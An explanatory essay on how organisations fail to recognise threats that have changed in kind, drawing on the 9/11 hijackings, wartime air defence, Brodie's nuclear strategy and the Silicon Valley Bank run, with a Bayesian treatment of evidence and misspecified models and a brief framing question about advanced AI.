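# Why organisations fail to recognise when a threat has changed in kind, and what this means for advanced AI

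## A response that no longer fits: the hijackings of 11 September 2001

Organisations that protect people from a danger, such as aviation authorities, armies and health ministries, write plans, train staff and buy equipment based on what they expect the danger to look like. Sometimes the danger changes so much that these preparations stop working. The organisation may not notice, and may keep doing what it did before or do more of it. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) now argue about whether this is happening again.

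The American response to the hijackings of 11 September 2001 is one of the best-documented cases. That morning, nineteen members of al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's Islamist network, seized four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon. The fourth crashed in a field in Pennsylvania as its passengers fought the hijackers. Almost three thousand people died. The United States had procedures for hijackings, and they had worked the last time air traffic controllers and the military needed to use them together.

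### Three assumptions and what followed from them

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran air traffic control, and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command, defended the airspace. At the *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004) of the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, staff said that the two agencies' joint procedures for responding to a hijacking rested on three assumptions: the hijacked aircraft would be easy to identify and would not try to vanish; there would be time to pass the problem up and down both chains of command; and the hijacking would take the traditional form, with no plan to use the aircraft as a missile.

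Because the pilot was assumed to still be at the controls, the pilot was expected to raise the alarm, by radio or by setting the transponder (the device that broadcasts an aircraft's identity and altitude) to the code 7500. *The First 109 Minutes*, an Air Force history (Jones, 2011), found that the FAA's hijack courses taught controllers to expect this confirmation. Without it, a controller had little evidence for telling a hijacked aircraft from a malfunctioning one.

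Since there would be time, the request for help could pass through several offices. The controller would tell a supervisor, and the news would go up to a hijack coordinator at FAA headquarters in Washington. The coordinator would ask the Pentagon's command centre for an escort. The command centre would seek approval from the office of the Secretary of Defense, and the order would then go down through NORAD to a fighter base.

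Since hijackers were expected to want to land and bargain, the fighters had little to do except watch. Their orders were to follow the airliner, report anything unusual and help with search and rescue in an emergency. The procedures put them five miles directly behind it so that they would be discreet. Some military staff had doubts. In Jones's account, one base commander recalled a standing joke that the real purpose of an escort was "plotting the wreckage".

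These rules suited the hijackings that people had seen. In February 1993 a man with what looked like a pistol took over Lufthansa Flight 592 soon after it left Frankfurt and made the pilot fly to New York. Robert Marr, who on 11 September would command the battle staff of NORAD's north-eastern sector, also worked on that case and remembered that fighters took over six hours to get behind the airliner. That was fast enough, because the pilot was still flying, the journey took most of a day, and the hijacker surrendered peacefully at Kennedy airport.

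### The morning of 11 September

This time the hijackers killed or disabled the pilots, so nobody sent the hijack code. On three of the aircraft they also switched off the transponder. *We Have Some Planes*, the opening chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 final report, describes minute by minute how the controllers interpreted this. American Airlines Flight 11 stopped answering its controller in Boston at 8:14, and its transponder signal disappeared at 8:21. The controller told his supervisor that something was seriously wrong, but neither suspected a hijacking, and the supervisor told him to follow the procedure for an aircraft with no radio. The controller realised it was a hijacking only when a hijacker, who probably did not know how to work the radio, broadcast a message meant for the passengers over the air traffic frequency just before 8:25.

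The controller in Indianapolis who was handling American 77 never got such a clue. He lost the aircraft from his screen at 8:56, knew nothing about New York, and concluded that it had suffered a serious electrical or mechanical failure. That inference was reasonable if hijacked pilots always find a way to report a hijacking. His centre asked the Air Force to look for a crashed aircraft. American 77 was by then flying east, and it went undetected for 36 minutes on its way to Washington.

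Staff in Boston skipped the chain of command and telephoned the NORAD sector directly, which gave the military the longest notice it had all morning. The times below come from Jones, who took them from the commission's findings.

| Flight | FAA staff believed it was in distress | FAA told the NORAD sector | Crash | Notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American 11 | 8:25 | 8:37 | 8:46 | about 9 minutes |
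| United 175 | 8:53 to 8:55 | 9:03 | 9:03 | effectively none |
| American 77 | 8:56 to 9:00 | 9:34, as missing | 9:37 | under 4 minutes |
| United 93 | 9:34 | 10:07 | 10:03 | none: the call came 4 minutes after the crash |

The 9:34 for United 93 is when FAA headquarters heard. The controller in charge of the flight had recognised the trouble at 9:28.

Jones partly attributes the events in this table to slow communication, arguing that better defence against a future attack depended on quicker recognition by the FAA and better communication with NORAD. Both would have helped, but they would probably not have been enough. According to the 9/11 Commission staff statement *Improvising a Homeland Defense* (2004), pilots over Washington still had orders not to shoot at 10:10, and the authorisation to bring down hijacked airliners did not reach the sector until 10:31. Fighters that caught American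 11 in time and followed their instructions, however many there were, could only have watched from five miles away as it hit the tower.

An organisation's *threat model* is its set of assumptions about who or what can cause harm, by what route and how fast. Its *response* is the set of plans, rules, forces and equipment it uses against the threat. The FAA and NORAD assumed that hijackers wanted to live and that pilots would keep flying. Their response included the code 7500, the ladder of approvals and the escort. The hijackers produced a *change in kind*, meaning roughly that the old response would have failed even on a much larger scale.

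### United 93

A third term, *updating*, means revising a belief as evidence arrives. The passengers of United 93 updated and then changed what they did within half an hour.

United Airlines Flight 93 left Newark at 8:42, more than 25 minutes late. The hijackers attacked at 9:28, forced the passengers to the back and claimed to have a bomb. At 9:32 one of them made, or tried to make, an announcement telling everyone to sit. Under the traditional threat model this was good advice, because the aircraft would be expected to land, somebody would negotiate, and resistance might get people killed. But passengers and crew began telephoning, and in at least five of the calls they discussed the attacks on the World Trade Center with people on the ground. According to one call, they voted on whether to rush the hijackers. The assault began at 9:57. The cockpit recorder picked up a passenger saying,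 "If we don't we'll die!" The hijackers crashed the aircraft at 10:03, about twenty minutes' flying time from Washington, where the 9/11 Commission believed they meant to hit the Capitol or the White House.

The passengers knew about the other aircraft and the controller in Indianapolis did not, which explains why they responded differently. It does not explain the response of FAA headquarters, which by 9:34 knew about both towers and had heard that hijackers held United 93. Two minutes later the control centre in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters, and the FAA's national command centre replied that people much higher up had to decide. At 9:49 the command centre put the question to headquarters, where an official answered "Uh, God, I don't know" and, a moment later, said that everybody had just left the room. The 9/11 Commission's staff established that nobody at headquarters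 ever asked the military for help with United 93.

So other differences probably mattered more. The passengers could see that hijackers had taken their aircraft and did not have to infer it from a missing radar signal. They could act on what they knew without passing it on to anyone else or getting approval. They also had less to lose by being wrong than an official did. An official who calls for a shootdown by mistake kills an airliner full of people, whereas the passengers had come to believe that they would die if they stayed in their seats.

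The passengers of United 93 also had time to act, partly by luck. Passengers on United 175 had worked out most of the same things earlier, but had only minutes left. At 8:59 one told his mother that people were thinking of storming the cockpit, and at 9:00 another, Peter Hanson, told his father he thought the hijackers meant to fly into a building. Their aircraft hit the South Tower at 9:03. The captain of United 93 had little time to act on what he learned, too. He received a written warning about cockpit intrusions at 9:24 and wrote back at 9:26 asking the airline's dispatcher to confirm it. The hijackers attacked at 9:28.

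### Why people ask the question of AI

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a computer. *Advanced AI* means AI systems at or beyond the most capable of 2026, and *transformative AI* is AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Companies and governments already have protections relevant to such systems, including access controls, software testing, criminal law and liability. Most were developed to deal with human wrongdoers or machines that carry out fixed instructions. An agent that chooses its own steps may be unlike either, and more of the same protection might then do as little good as more escorts. But it may turn out to be a fairly familiar kind of unreliable software, in which case more testing and tighter access controls are sensible. Experts disagree about this.

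Officials had a similar disagreement before the attacks and never resolved it. "Foresight—and Hindsight", a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, describes senior officials who were unsure whether al-Qaeda was a nastier version of the terrorism America had lived with for decades or something radically new. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism adviser, was still asking for a decision on this a week before the attacks.

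### Two traps in studying such cases

The officials can seem obtuse partly because of *hindsight bias*, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overestimate how predictable it was. The standard experiments are those of the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, from 1975. The essay *Hindsight bias* describes how five groups of students read about an unfamiliar episode, such as the 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. The experimenter told each of four groups that a different one of these outcomes had happened, and told the fifth group nothing about the outcome.

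*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) reported that hearing an outcome made people rate it as more likely to have happened, whether or not the report was true. It also changed which details of the story seemed relevant. In two further experiments, people were largely unaware of the effect. They overestimated what they would have known without the answer, and what others had known without it.

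In a more recent experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew the actual outcome gave it an average probability of 58.85% when asked to judge in hindsight, and 49.22% when then asked to judge as if in foresight. The drop of about ten percentage points suggests that people can partly correct themselves when asked. Attempts to replicate the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures, one of them a preregistered study from 2025.

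The best protection against hindsight bias is to read what people wrote before the event. Fischhoff's model for this was Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, which showed how noise had buried the signals of that attack. In his book *Judgment and Decision Making*, he credited it as a strong influence on his research. The 9/11 Commission also quoted Wohlstetter, then examined documents from before the attacks. In August 1999 the FAA's intelligence office listed a suicide hijacking among the things bin Laden might attempt. Its analysts judged it unlikely because it would leave no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. NORAD's planners had considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas would crash into the Pentagon, but dropped it as unrealistic and a distraction from their main subject, a war in Korea.

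These documents show that officials had already thought of suicide hijackings. But Clarke testified that warnings about al-Qaeda and other terrorist threats numbered in the tens of thousands and probably more, and a speculative note about suicide hijackers would have been one of them. The most telling detail is that the analysts' reason for setting the idea aside assumed that hijackers want to negotiate, which was the point in question.

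The other mistake is choosing cases because they ended badly. Someone who studies only disasters will find an ignored warning and an outdated assumption in nearly all of them, but won't learn how often people ignore warnings or rely on old assumptions and come to no harm. The sample should also include the Lufthansa hijacking, where the same assumptions worked well, and false alarms, in which people act on a change in the threat that has not happened.

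Several false alarms followed that same morning, once people had grasped what the hijackers were doing. At 9:21 the FAA told the NORAD sector that American 11 was still in the air and heading for Washington. The sector launched fighters from Virginia to intercept it, but the plane had hit the North Tower 35 minutes earlier. Controllers in Boston guessed from the type and route of Delta Flight 1989 that it might also have been hijacked. It had not been, but the sector sent fighters after it from Ohio and Michigan. At about 10:30 people in the White House shelter heard that another hijacked aircraft was five to ten miles away. The aircraft was actually a medical helicopter, and Vice President Dick Cheney authorised fighters to shoot it down.

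## Change in degree and change in kind

More fighter escorts would not have helped on 11 September, and the same reasoning can serve as a general test. A threat has changed in degree if an organisation could still contain the harm by expanding its present response as far as is feasible, and in kind if it could not.

Let H(r) be the harm done when the organisation applies an amount r of its response, L the most harm it can accept, and R the largest amount of the response it could feasibly apply. While the response works, H(r) is no greater than L. After a change in degree, the current amount may be too little, but some amount up to R brings the harm back down to L. After a change in kind, no amount up to R is enough to bring the harm down to L.

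Enlarging a response can fail in two ways. The extra units may do nothing, as with the escorts, or each may help a little but the organisation runs out of money, staff or time before the harm becomes tolerable. It makes sense to call both a change in kind, because in both situations the organisation should stop enlarging the old response and look for another, although the second could fairly be described as a very large change in degree.

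The answer also depends on whose response is being considered. In June 1944 Germany began attacking London with the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft carrying about a ton of explosive. Britain had prepared belts of fighters, guns and barrage balloons. According to Alexander, an RAF group captain, the defenders brought down only 33 of the 244 V-1s launched on the night of 15–16 June, and 70 landed on London. Commanders then reorganised the defence, and by late August they were stopping most of the V-1s that came over. They still relied on fighters, guns and balloons, though the guns had moved and had better fuses and radar, so for them this was roughly a change in degree.

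The V-2 followed in September. It was a rocket with a similar warhead, but it arrived without warning and no fighter or gun could stop it. This was a change in kind for the gun crews, and doubling the number of guns would have saved nobody. The rescue squads who dug people out of collapsed houses were still dealing with explosions of about the size they already knew, and more squads would have helped.

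### The arithmetic of the atomic bomb

Bernard Brodie was a naval theorist at Yale when the United States bombed Hiroshima. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* recounts that he stopped studying sea power within days and began work on *The Absolute Weapon*, a book on nuclear strategy published in 1946. He edited the book and wrote two of its chapters, one of which explains why a good air defence would fail against the atomic bomb.

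Bombing with ordinary explosives depends on sending the same aircraft back many times, so a defence can win even if it misses nine in ten bombers on each raid. If it shoots down 10% of the force each time and nobody replaces the losses, only about 35% of the bombers remain after ten raids (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Brodie took losses of about 10% per raid as the most an air force could bear, because beyond that it might wear out faster than its enemy.

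An aircraft with an atomic bomb needs to get through only once. Brodie estimated that doing the same damage to Hiroshima with ordinary bombs would have taken at least 500 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). The table applies that figure to an attacker that has 500 bombers and flies them until none are left. It assumes that any bomber shot down is lost before it drops its bombs, so N(1 − q)/q ordinary bomb loads arrive in total.

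| Share shot down on each raid | Ordinary bombs: damage over the whole campaign, in Hiroshimas | Atomic bombs: aircraft that get through on the first raid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 | 450 |
| 50% | 1 | 250 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 50 |
| 96% | 0.04 | 20 |

Brodie thought that one to ten bombs would destroy any city, so the 20 aircraft in the bottom row might destroy between two and twenty cities. The same defence would have reduced ordinary bombing to almost nothing.

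The 96% figure comes from the defence of London on 28 August 1944, the defenders' best day, when they shot down 97 of the 101 V-1s that approached and four reached the city. Brodie remarked that if those four had been atomic bombs, the survivors would not have thought it a good record. It was a good record against V-1s because a city could absorb the harm that four of them did. Time reported that over 80 days 2,300 V-1s reached British targets and the attacks killed 5,817 people, about two and a half for each V-1 that arrived. At that rate, four V-1s would kill perhaps ten people, whereas the single bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed tens of thousands.

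A bigger defence would probably not have closed the gap. If the defenders have an independent 96% chance of stopping each of 101 missiles, their chance of stopping them all is 0.96¹⁰¹, or less than 2%. To have an even chance, they would need a 99.3% chance of stopping each one. The attacker can also send more missiles. Brodie imagined a country that owned 5,000 atomic bombs and needed 500 hits to wreck its enemy's industry. It could lose nine in every ten bombs and still succeed. Brodie thought there was very little chance that a defence would ever exist, though he did not claim to have proved that none would.

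Brodie (1946) argued in *Implications for Military Policy*, the book's more famous chapter, that the main change was in speed. Ordinary bombs could destroy a city just as thoroughly, but the atomic bomb would "concentrate the violence in terms of time". Much of the old response had relied on having time. When an enemy needed a great air force to destroy a city, its people could be warned and sheltered. This would be much harder if a few aircraft at extreme altitude could destroy it.

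Brodie concluded that the United States instead needed a guaranteed ability to retaliate. The military had existed mainly to win wars, but from now on, he wrote, "its chief purpose must be to avert them." Defence fails because a few bombers are enough to attack with, but for the same reason a few surviving bombers are enough to retaliate with. Brodie thought that even a good chance of retaliation would deter an aggressor.

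### Whether nuclear war is still war

Many officers at the time thought the atomic bomb was a change in degree. Admiral Chester Nimitz said in October 1945 that people had so far found a counter to every weapon. Some Army Air Forces officers said that two days of routine bombing could have done the same damage to Hiroshima. Major Alexander de Seversky argues in *Air Power*, a later case for the long-range bomber, that the bomb was a new weapon but did not call for a new strategy.

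Brodie answered the first two claims. He wrote that past counters had usually been partial, and that a partial counter is good enough against submarines or shells. In response to the claim about two days of routine bombing, he argued that an air force that could spare 500 bombers for Hiroshima could, with atomic bombs, destroy 500 cities like it in the same time.

The argument returned in the 1970s and 1980s, when both superpowers had thousands of warheads. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau summed up one side in the title of a 1976 essay, *The Fallacy of Thinking Conventionally about Nuclear Weapons* (reprinted as Morgenthau 2018). A year earlier, he had written that more military power no longer necessarily brought more political power, contrary to all earlier experience. A nuclear threat could still coerce a country that was unable to reply in kind. In the 1980s, Robert Jervis made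 the related argument that once each side can destroy the other no matter what the other does, having more weapons protects nobody, and planners who compare warheads as they would compare tanks are using the wrong model.

The planners whom Morgenthau and Jervis criticised favoured *counterforce*, aiming at the enemy's weapons instead of its cities. Ford described it as an idea from the Air Force and the RAND Corporation that supposedly offered controllable ways of fighting a nuclear war, and that had become established American strategy without real debate. Its best-known defenders were Colin Gray and Keith Payne, who published "Victory Is Possible" in *Foreign Policy* in 1980. They argued that a threat that would be suicidal to carry out may not deter anyone, so the United States should plan to win. They thought strikes on Soviet forces, together with civil defence and missile defence, could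 hold American deaths to about 20 million.

This dispute is partly about L, the harm a country can accept. Gray and Payne regarded 20 million deaths as a loss from which the country could recover, while most of their critics would not have considered that harm contained. The two sides also disagreed about R, in particular how far defences could grow. The critics seem to have the stronger case on R, because if strikes and defences together stopped 95% of several thousand warheads, hundreds would still arrive. Gray and Payne's point about credibility is harder to dismiss, since Brodie's policy also works only if the enemy believes the country would retaliate. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, and each side in the dispute can credit that to the strategy it prefers.

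The bomb also left much military work unchanged. The international relations scholar Stephen Walt, in *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"*, noted that the United States had fought at least five significant wars since 1945 and so hardly seemed to be following Brodie's advice. For an army fighting an opponent without nuclear weapons, most of the old response still applied.

### Silicon Valley Bank: an old danger at a new speed

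Few people now dispute that the atomic bomb was something new, but bank runs long predate it. Banks invest or lend most of what depositors give them, so they cannot repay everyone at once, and depositors who fear for their money have a reason to withdraw it before others do. RAND's *Financial Panic in the Age of Digital Banking and Social Media* (2023) traces such panics in America back to 1819, but singles out the run on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in March 2023 for its mixture of technology and fast-spreading beliefs.

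Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology and life-science companies. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-dated securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's own review, reports that 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, against 41% at comparable large banks. On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day. The bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, and the California regulator closed it that morning.

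The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* cites estimates from 2008 of about $10 billion leaving Wachovia over 8 days and $19 billion leaving Washington Mutual over 16. In dollars per day, the run on SVB was more than thirty times as fast as either. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* puts SVB's loss at 25% of its deposits in one day, with another 62% due to leave the next. First Republic, another bank that failed that spring, lost 57% over one to two weeks.

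Banks commonly guard against runs by holding assets they can quickly turn into cash. Regulators measure this buffer with the *liquidity coverage ratio*, which compares those assets with the outflow of money expected during a month of stress. A bank passes at 100%. The economist Darrell Duffie observes that more deposits left SVB in a single day than the rule had allowed for in a month. SVB was not yet subject to the ratio, but the Federal Reserve calculated that it would have scored 102.5% under the lighter version for banks of its class at the end of February, nine days before the run.

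A larger buffer would probably not have been enough. The Federal Reserve estimated that, under the stricter rules that applied before 2019, SVB would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. Researchers at Yale, working from public accounts, found a larger gap. According to Finadium, they estimated that SVB's full ratio was 75% at the end of 2022, which left it $18 billion short of passing and $36 billion short of the 125% that the largest American banks typically hold. Those figures imply that SVB had about $54 billion in liquid assets and would have needed about $90 billion to match the largest banks. Depositors were on course to withdraw more than $140 billion in two days. A bank that kept enough cash to cover that could hardly have lent or invested anything, so once the run had begun, the threat seems to have changed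 in kind as far as the buffer was concerned.

The buffer might have been more useful earlier. With more cash, SVB might not have had to sell securities at a loss, and depositors might not have panicked. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* conclude that tougher requirements may not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

For the bank's supervisors it was much closer to a change in degree. In the letter published with its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) blames "a textbook case of mismanagement". SVB had removed the hedges that protected it against rising rates, and it had repeatedly failed its own liquidity tests. When it collapsed it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required it to fix its risk management, but the bank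 failed before they delivered it. Kupiec (2023) went further, testifying to the Senate banking committee that anyone could have seen the bank's precarious state in its ordinary regulatory filings. If he is right, the old tools would have worked if supervisors had used them sooner and more forcefully.

SVB had never taken the Federal Reserve's stress test, but the 2022 test would not have exposed its losses from rising interest rates, however many times supervisors ran it. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* points out that the test's harshest scenario had interest rates on government bonds falling.

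The government as a whole could still contain the harm to depositors. Two days after SVB closed, it guaranteed all the bank's deposits, including the uninsured ones, which was deposit insurance on a larger scale.

People who see a change in kind usually point to phones and social media. Duffie cites figures showing that three large American banks went from about 20 million mobile banking customers to roughly 120 million in twelve years. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, disagreed with that emphasis. In a speech quoted by GARP (2024), an association of risk professionals, he accepted that digital banking and social media had sped up the run but denied that they were the underlying weakness. The Texas Bankers Association's *FDIC releases analysis of 2023 bank failures* (2026) summarises a study by the deposit insurer, which found that a small number of large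 depositors held much of the money at SVB, Signature and First Republic. So the speed may reflect who those banks' customers were more than how bank runs work in general. A bank with thousands of small insured accounts might still face the slower kind of run.

### Extremes, surprises, drift and the unimagined

A *rare extreme event* is an unusually bad instance of a threat that has not changed. A river's highest flood in a century may overwhelm every wall the town could afford, but the odds of such a flood next year are the same as before, and the walls will still hold in most years. If the river has changed course, the town needs a different plan. The town may not be able to tell from a single flood which of these has happened.

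Whether a threat has changed in kind depends on what the response can do, not on whether people expected the threat. The attack on Pearl Harbor was a surprise, but Brodie did not think the American fleet had met something that guns could not handle. He complained that the ships had almost no anti-aircraft defence. The navy's ordnance chief estimated that, two years after the attack, the close-in anti-aircraft fire of the older battleships was at least 100 times as effective. In that respect the air attack called for more of a known response. The nuclear threat that Brodie described in 1946 was a change in kind, but newspaper readers had known about it since Hiroshima.

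*Drift* describes how fast a change arrives. Mobile banking grew over more than a decade, and no single new customer affected any bank's safety. Slow growth like this can still push a threat past the point where even the largest feasible response is too small. It can also continue for a long time and remain a change in degree.

An event can also be a change in kind even if people had already thought of it. Officials had listed suicide hijackings before 2001. Conversely, a fire with a cause no one has thought of need not be a change in kind, because a fire brigade can still put it out with water.

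### Can anyone run the test beforehand?

The test concerns what would happen if a threat took a certain form, so people can sometimes apply it on paper before the threat takes that form. They need a precise description of how the response works, a rough idea of how far it could grow, an agreed limit on acceptable harm, and a description of the possible new threat that is detailed enough to compare with these. Applying the test in advance helps address the objection that "in kind" is just a label people attach to a threat after the response has failed, which is a serious worry because of hindsight bias.

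Brodie had these in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. He knew roughly how large an area one bomb destroyed, how far a B-29 could fly and how well London had defended itself. A planner before 2001 could have checked the escort rules against a hijacker who meant to crash the plane. An examiner with SVB's filings could have asked how the bank would pay if a quarter of its deposits left in a day. According to its own review, the Federal Reserve did not expressly consider changes in how depositors behave when it monitored the banking industry.

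Sometimes an input is missing. People may not know how the threat causes harm, so they cannot say how the response would affect it. They may also badly misjudge how far the response can improve. On the night of 15–16 June 1944, the defenders of London shot down under 14% of the V-1s, and an observer might reasonably have concluded that guns and fighters were useless against them. Ten weeks later, the defenders shot down 96% in a day. People who disagree about how much harm is tolerable, as Gray and Payne did with their critics, can accept the same calculation and reach opposite conclusions. For advanced AI, people dispute several of these inputs at once.

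Even from a clear answer, an organisation learns only that its response would fail against a certain threat, not whether that threat exists or how likely it is. Brodie's advice for this situation was fairly modest. He argued that, since none of his premises about the bomb was obviously untrue, a defence programme could be adequate only if it took account of the chance that they were right.

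## Why evidence added piece by piece may not reveal a shift

An organisation that has to judge whether a new threat exists usually has only scattered clues, none of which settles much alone. Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine them, and it is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing a clue if the threat has changed, divided by the probability of seeing it if the threat hasn't.

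Suppose some officials think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the threat they guard against has changed in kind, which is odds of 1 to 999. They should expect an unexplained fault report in 30% of weeks if the threat has changed and in 10% of weeks if it hasn't, so each report is three times as likely if the threat has changed. To get the figure of 30%, the officials need a *rival model*, an alternative account of the threat detailed enough to predict what they would see if it were true. The fault report is a *discriminating indicator*, because the old threat model and the rival model predict it at different rates.

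One report moves the odds to 3 to 999, a probability of about 0.3%. Six reports move them to 729 to 999, or 42%, and a seventh moves them to 2,187 to 999, or 69%. Although every report carries the same weight, the first three together raise the probability by about 2.5 percentage points, while the fifth, sixth and seventh raise it by about 61.

The starting probability has only a modest effect on how many reports the officials need. If they initially consider the shift ten times less likely, they need about two more reports to reach the same level of confidence. Even if they start at one in a million, they pass 50% with the thirteenth report.

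Two simplifications make the evidence for a shift look stronger than it is. The calculation treats the reports as independent, but if all seven come from one faulty sensor, they should count as roughly one. It also ignores weeks without a report. Such a week is slightly more likely if nothing has changed (90% against 70%), so it should multiply the odds of a shift by 7/9. With those weeks included, officials who reason perfectly would typically need about 45 weeks after a real shift to reach even odds.

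### Three ways to lose the evidence

Officials can explain each report away as it comes in, perhaps as a technician's mistake or the result of bad weather. They then drop the report, return to their estimate of 1 in 1,000, and judge the next report as if it were the first. Their estimate never rises above 0.3%, however many reports they see. Israeli intelligence analysts did something like this before the 1973 war.

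Each explanation may be sensible on its own, which makes the mistake hard for officials to see. But the 10% figure already accounts for technicians' errors and bad weather, since those are why reports arrive when nothing has changed. Officials who discount a report again because it might have an innocent cause are counting that cause twice. They would be right to drop the report if they checked and found that a technician had made a mistake. An organisation can get the same result without anyone explaining reports away, if seven offices receive one report each and don't share them.

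Officials can also keep every report but interpret it using what they already believe. If they are confident that nothing has changed, they may expect such a report in 25% of ordinary weeks instead of 10%. Each report is then only 1.2 times as likely under a shift (30/25), and they need 38 of them before the probability of a shift passes 50%. They have used their old belief twice, once to set the starting odds and again to decide how much each report counts.

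| Reports | Each counts as 3 times likelier | Each counts as 1.2 times likelier | Each is explained away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.12% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.17% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 42% | 0.30% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 69% | 0.36% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 98% | 0.62% | 0.1% |
| 38 | over 99.99% | just over 50% | 0.1% |

People sometimes give unwelcome evidence too much weight. De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues (2020) asked subjects to predict the value of a good, first after seeing someone else's prediction and again after receiving a private signal. Subjects weighed the signal about as Bayes' rule requires when it agreed with their first belief, but overweighted it when it contradicted that belief. They had held the belief only briefly and had taken it from a stranger, so the result may not apply to an assumption that an agency has trained people on for twenty years.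 Bervoets, Faure and Renou cite evidence that people react less to each new observation the more observations they already have. Although this is sensible when estimating a fixed quantity, it is dangerous if the quantity can change.

The third way to lose the evidence is to start by giving a shift zero probability. Zero multiplied by any number is still zero, so no number of reports will help. Molavi (2021) argues in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality* that when an observer sees what a person does but not the information the person receives, Bayes' rule rules out only that the person comes to believe something they first gave no chance at all. This should make people careful about calling an organisation irrational in hindsight, because almost any slow response fits some combination of starting beliefs and private information.

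Leaving a possibility off the list has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Officials are more likely to leave it off, since few would write down a zero if asked.

### When the truth is not on the list

Suppose the officials consider two possibilities, a quiet year with fault reports in 10% of weeks and a busy year with reports in 20%. They have not thought of the shift, which would produce reports in 30% of weeks. The shift then happens, and they receive 16 reports over the next 52 weeks.

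Each report doubles the odds in favour of a busy year, and each quiet week multiplies them by 8/9. If the officials began at even odds, they finish at more than 900 to 1. Their arithmetic is correct, but they are over 99.8% sure of something false. Because a busy year is a change in degree, they will probably ask for more of the existing response.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens in general as evidence accumulates and none of the models under consideration is true. Under certain conditions, belief ends up confined to a particular set of those models. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this kind of result to much larger families of models, and showed that belief gathers around the ones closest to the truth. They measured closeness by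 the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the truth and the model. For the busy year this is

0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.8) ≈ 0.03

and for the quiet year it is about 0.15. The busy year is the least bad of the wrong models, so belief settles there.

Belief may never settle, as in an example Berk gave. This can happen when two wrong models are equally close to the truth and chance makes the evidence favour first one and then the other. Learning is harder still when what people see depends on what they do. An agency that inspects only the places where the old threat would appear gets little evidence about anything else. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies learners of this sort, whose actions sometimes never settle either.

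The officials could have noticed a problem, because if the year was busy in the ordinary way, the chance of 16 or more reports was only about 4%. But Bayes' rule only compares the models on the list with each other, so applying it doesn't check whether even the best of them fits the evidence.

### Dropping a model, and adding a possibility

Economists have proposed rules that do include such a check. *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2010) describes an investor who ranks several economic models by plausibility and acts only on the most plausible one. When news arrives, she checks how probable her model had made it. If the probability is above some threshold, she keeps the model and applies Bayes' rule within it. If the probability is at or below the threshold, as it might be in a financial crisis, she updates her full ranking of models by Bayes' rule and adopts whichever is now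 most plausible.

Ortoleva offers this mainly as a description of how people behave. It allows for their tendency to overreact to dramatic news and also covers news that had zero probability under the model, for which Bayes' rule is undefined.

Even with this rule, the officials may recognise the shift no sooner than an ordinary Bayesian would. Suppose they act on the old threat model, give the shift a probability of 1 in 1,000, and set the threshold for rejecting a model at 5%. Two reports in successive weeks have a probability of only 1% under the old model (10% × 10%), so the officials reject it and return to their ranking. But the updated ranking still favours the old model by 999 to 9, so they adopt it again. They switch only at the seventh report, when an ordinary Bayesian's probability for the shift would also pass 50%. Until then they act as if the shift were impossible, whereas the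 Bayesian could already have been hedging against it.

The officials do eventually reach the right conclusion, which they would not have done if they had started from a probability of zero. *Conditional Hypothesis Testing Systems under Non-Bayesian Updating* (Luo and Qian, 2022) showed that the order in which news arrives does not affect the final belief under Ortoleva's rule. Officials who follow the rule therefore can't lose evidence by taking it in small pieces, and someone who discards each clue and starts again is not following it.

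A standard objection to departing from Bayes' rule is that it exposes people to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look acceptable to them but together guarantee a loss. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, showed that the guaranteed losses are small for someone who changes model only rarely, so an organisation can occasionally break Bayes' rule to change its model while keeping such losses small.

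The larger gap in Ortoleva's account is that the new model must already be in the ranking of models he calls "conceivable". An official who has never thought of the shift therefore has no model of it to switch to.

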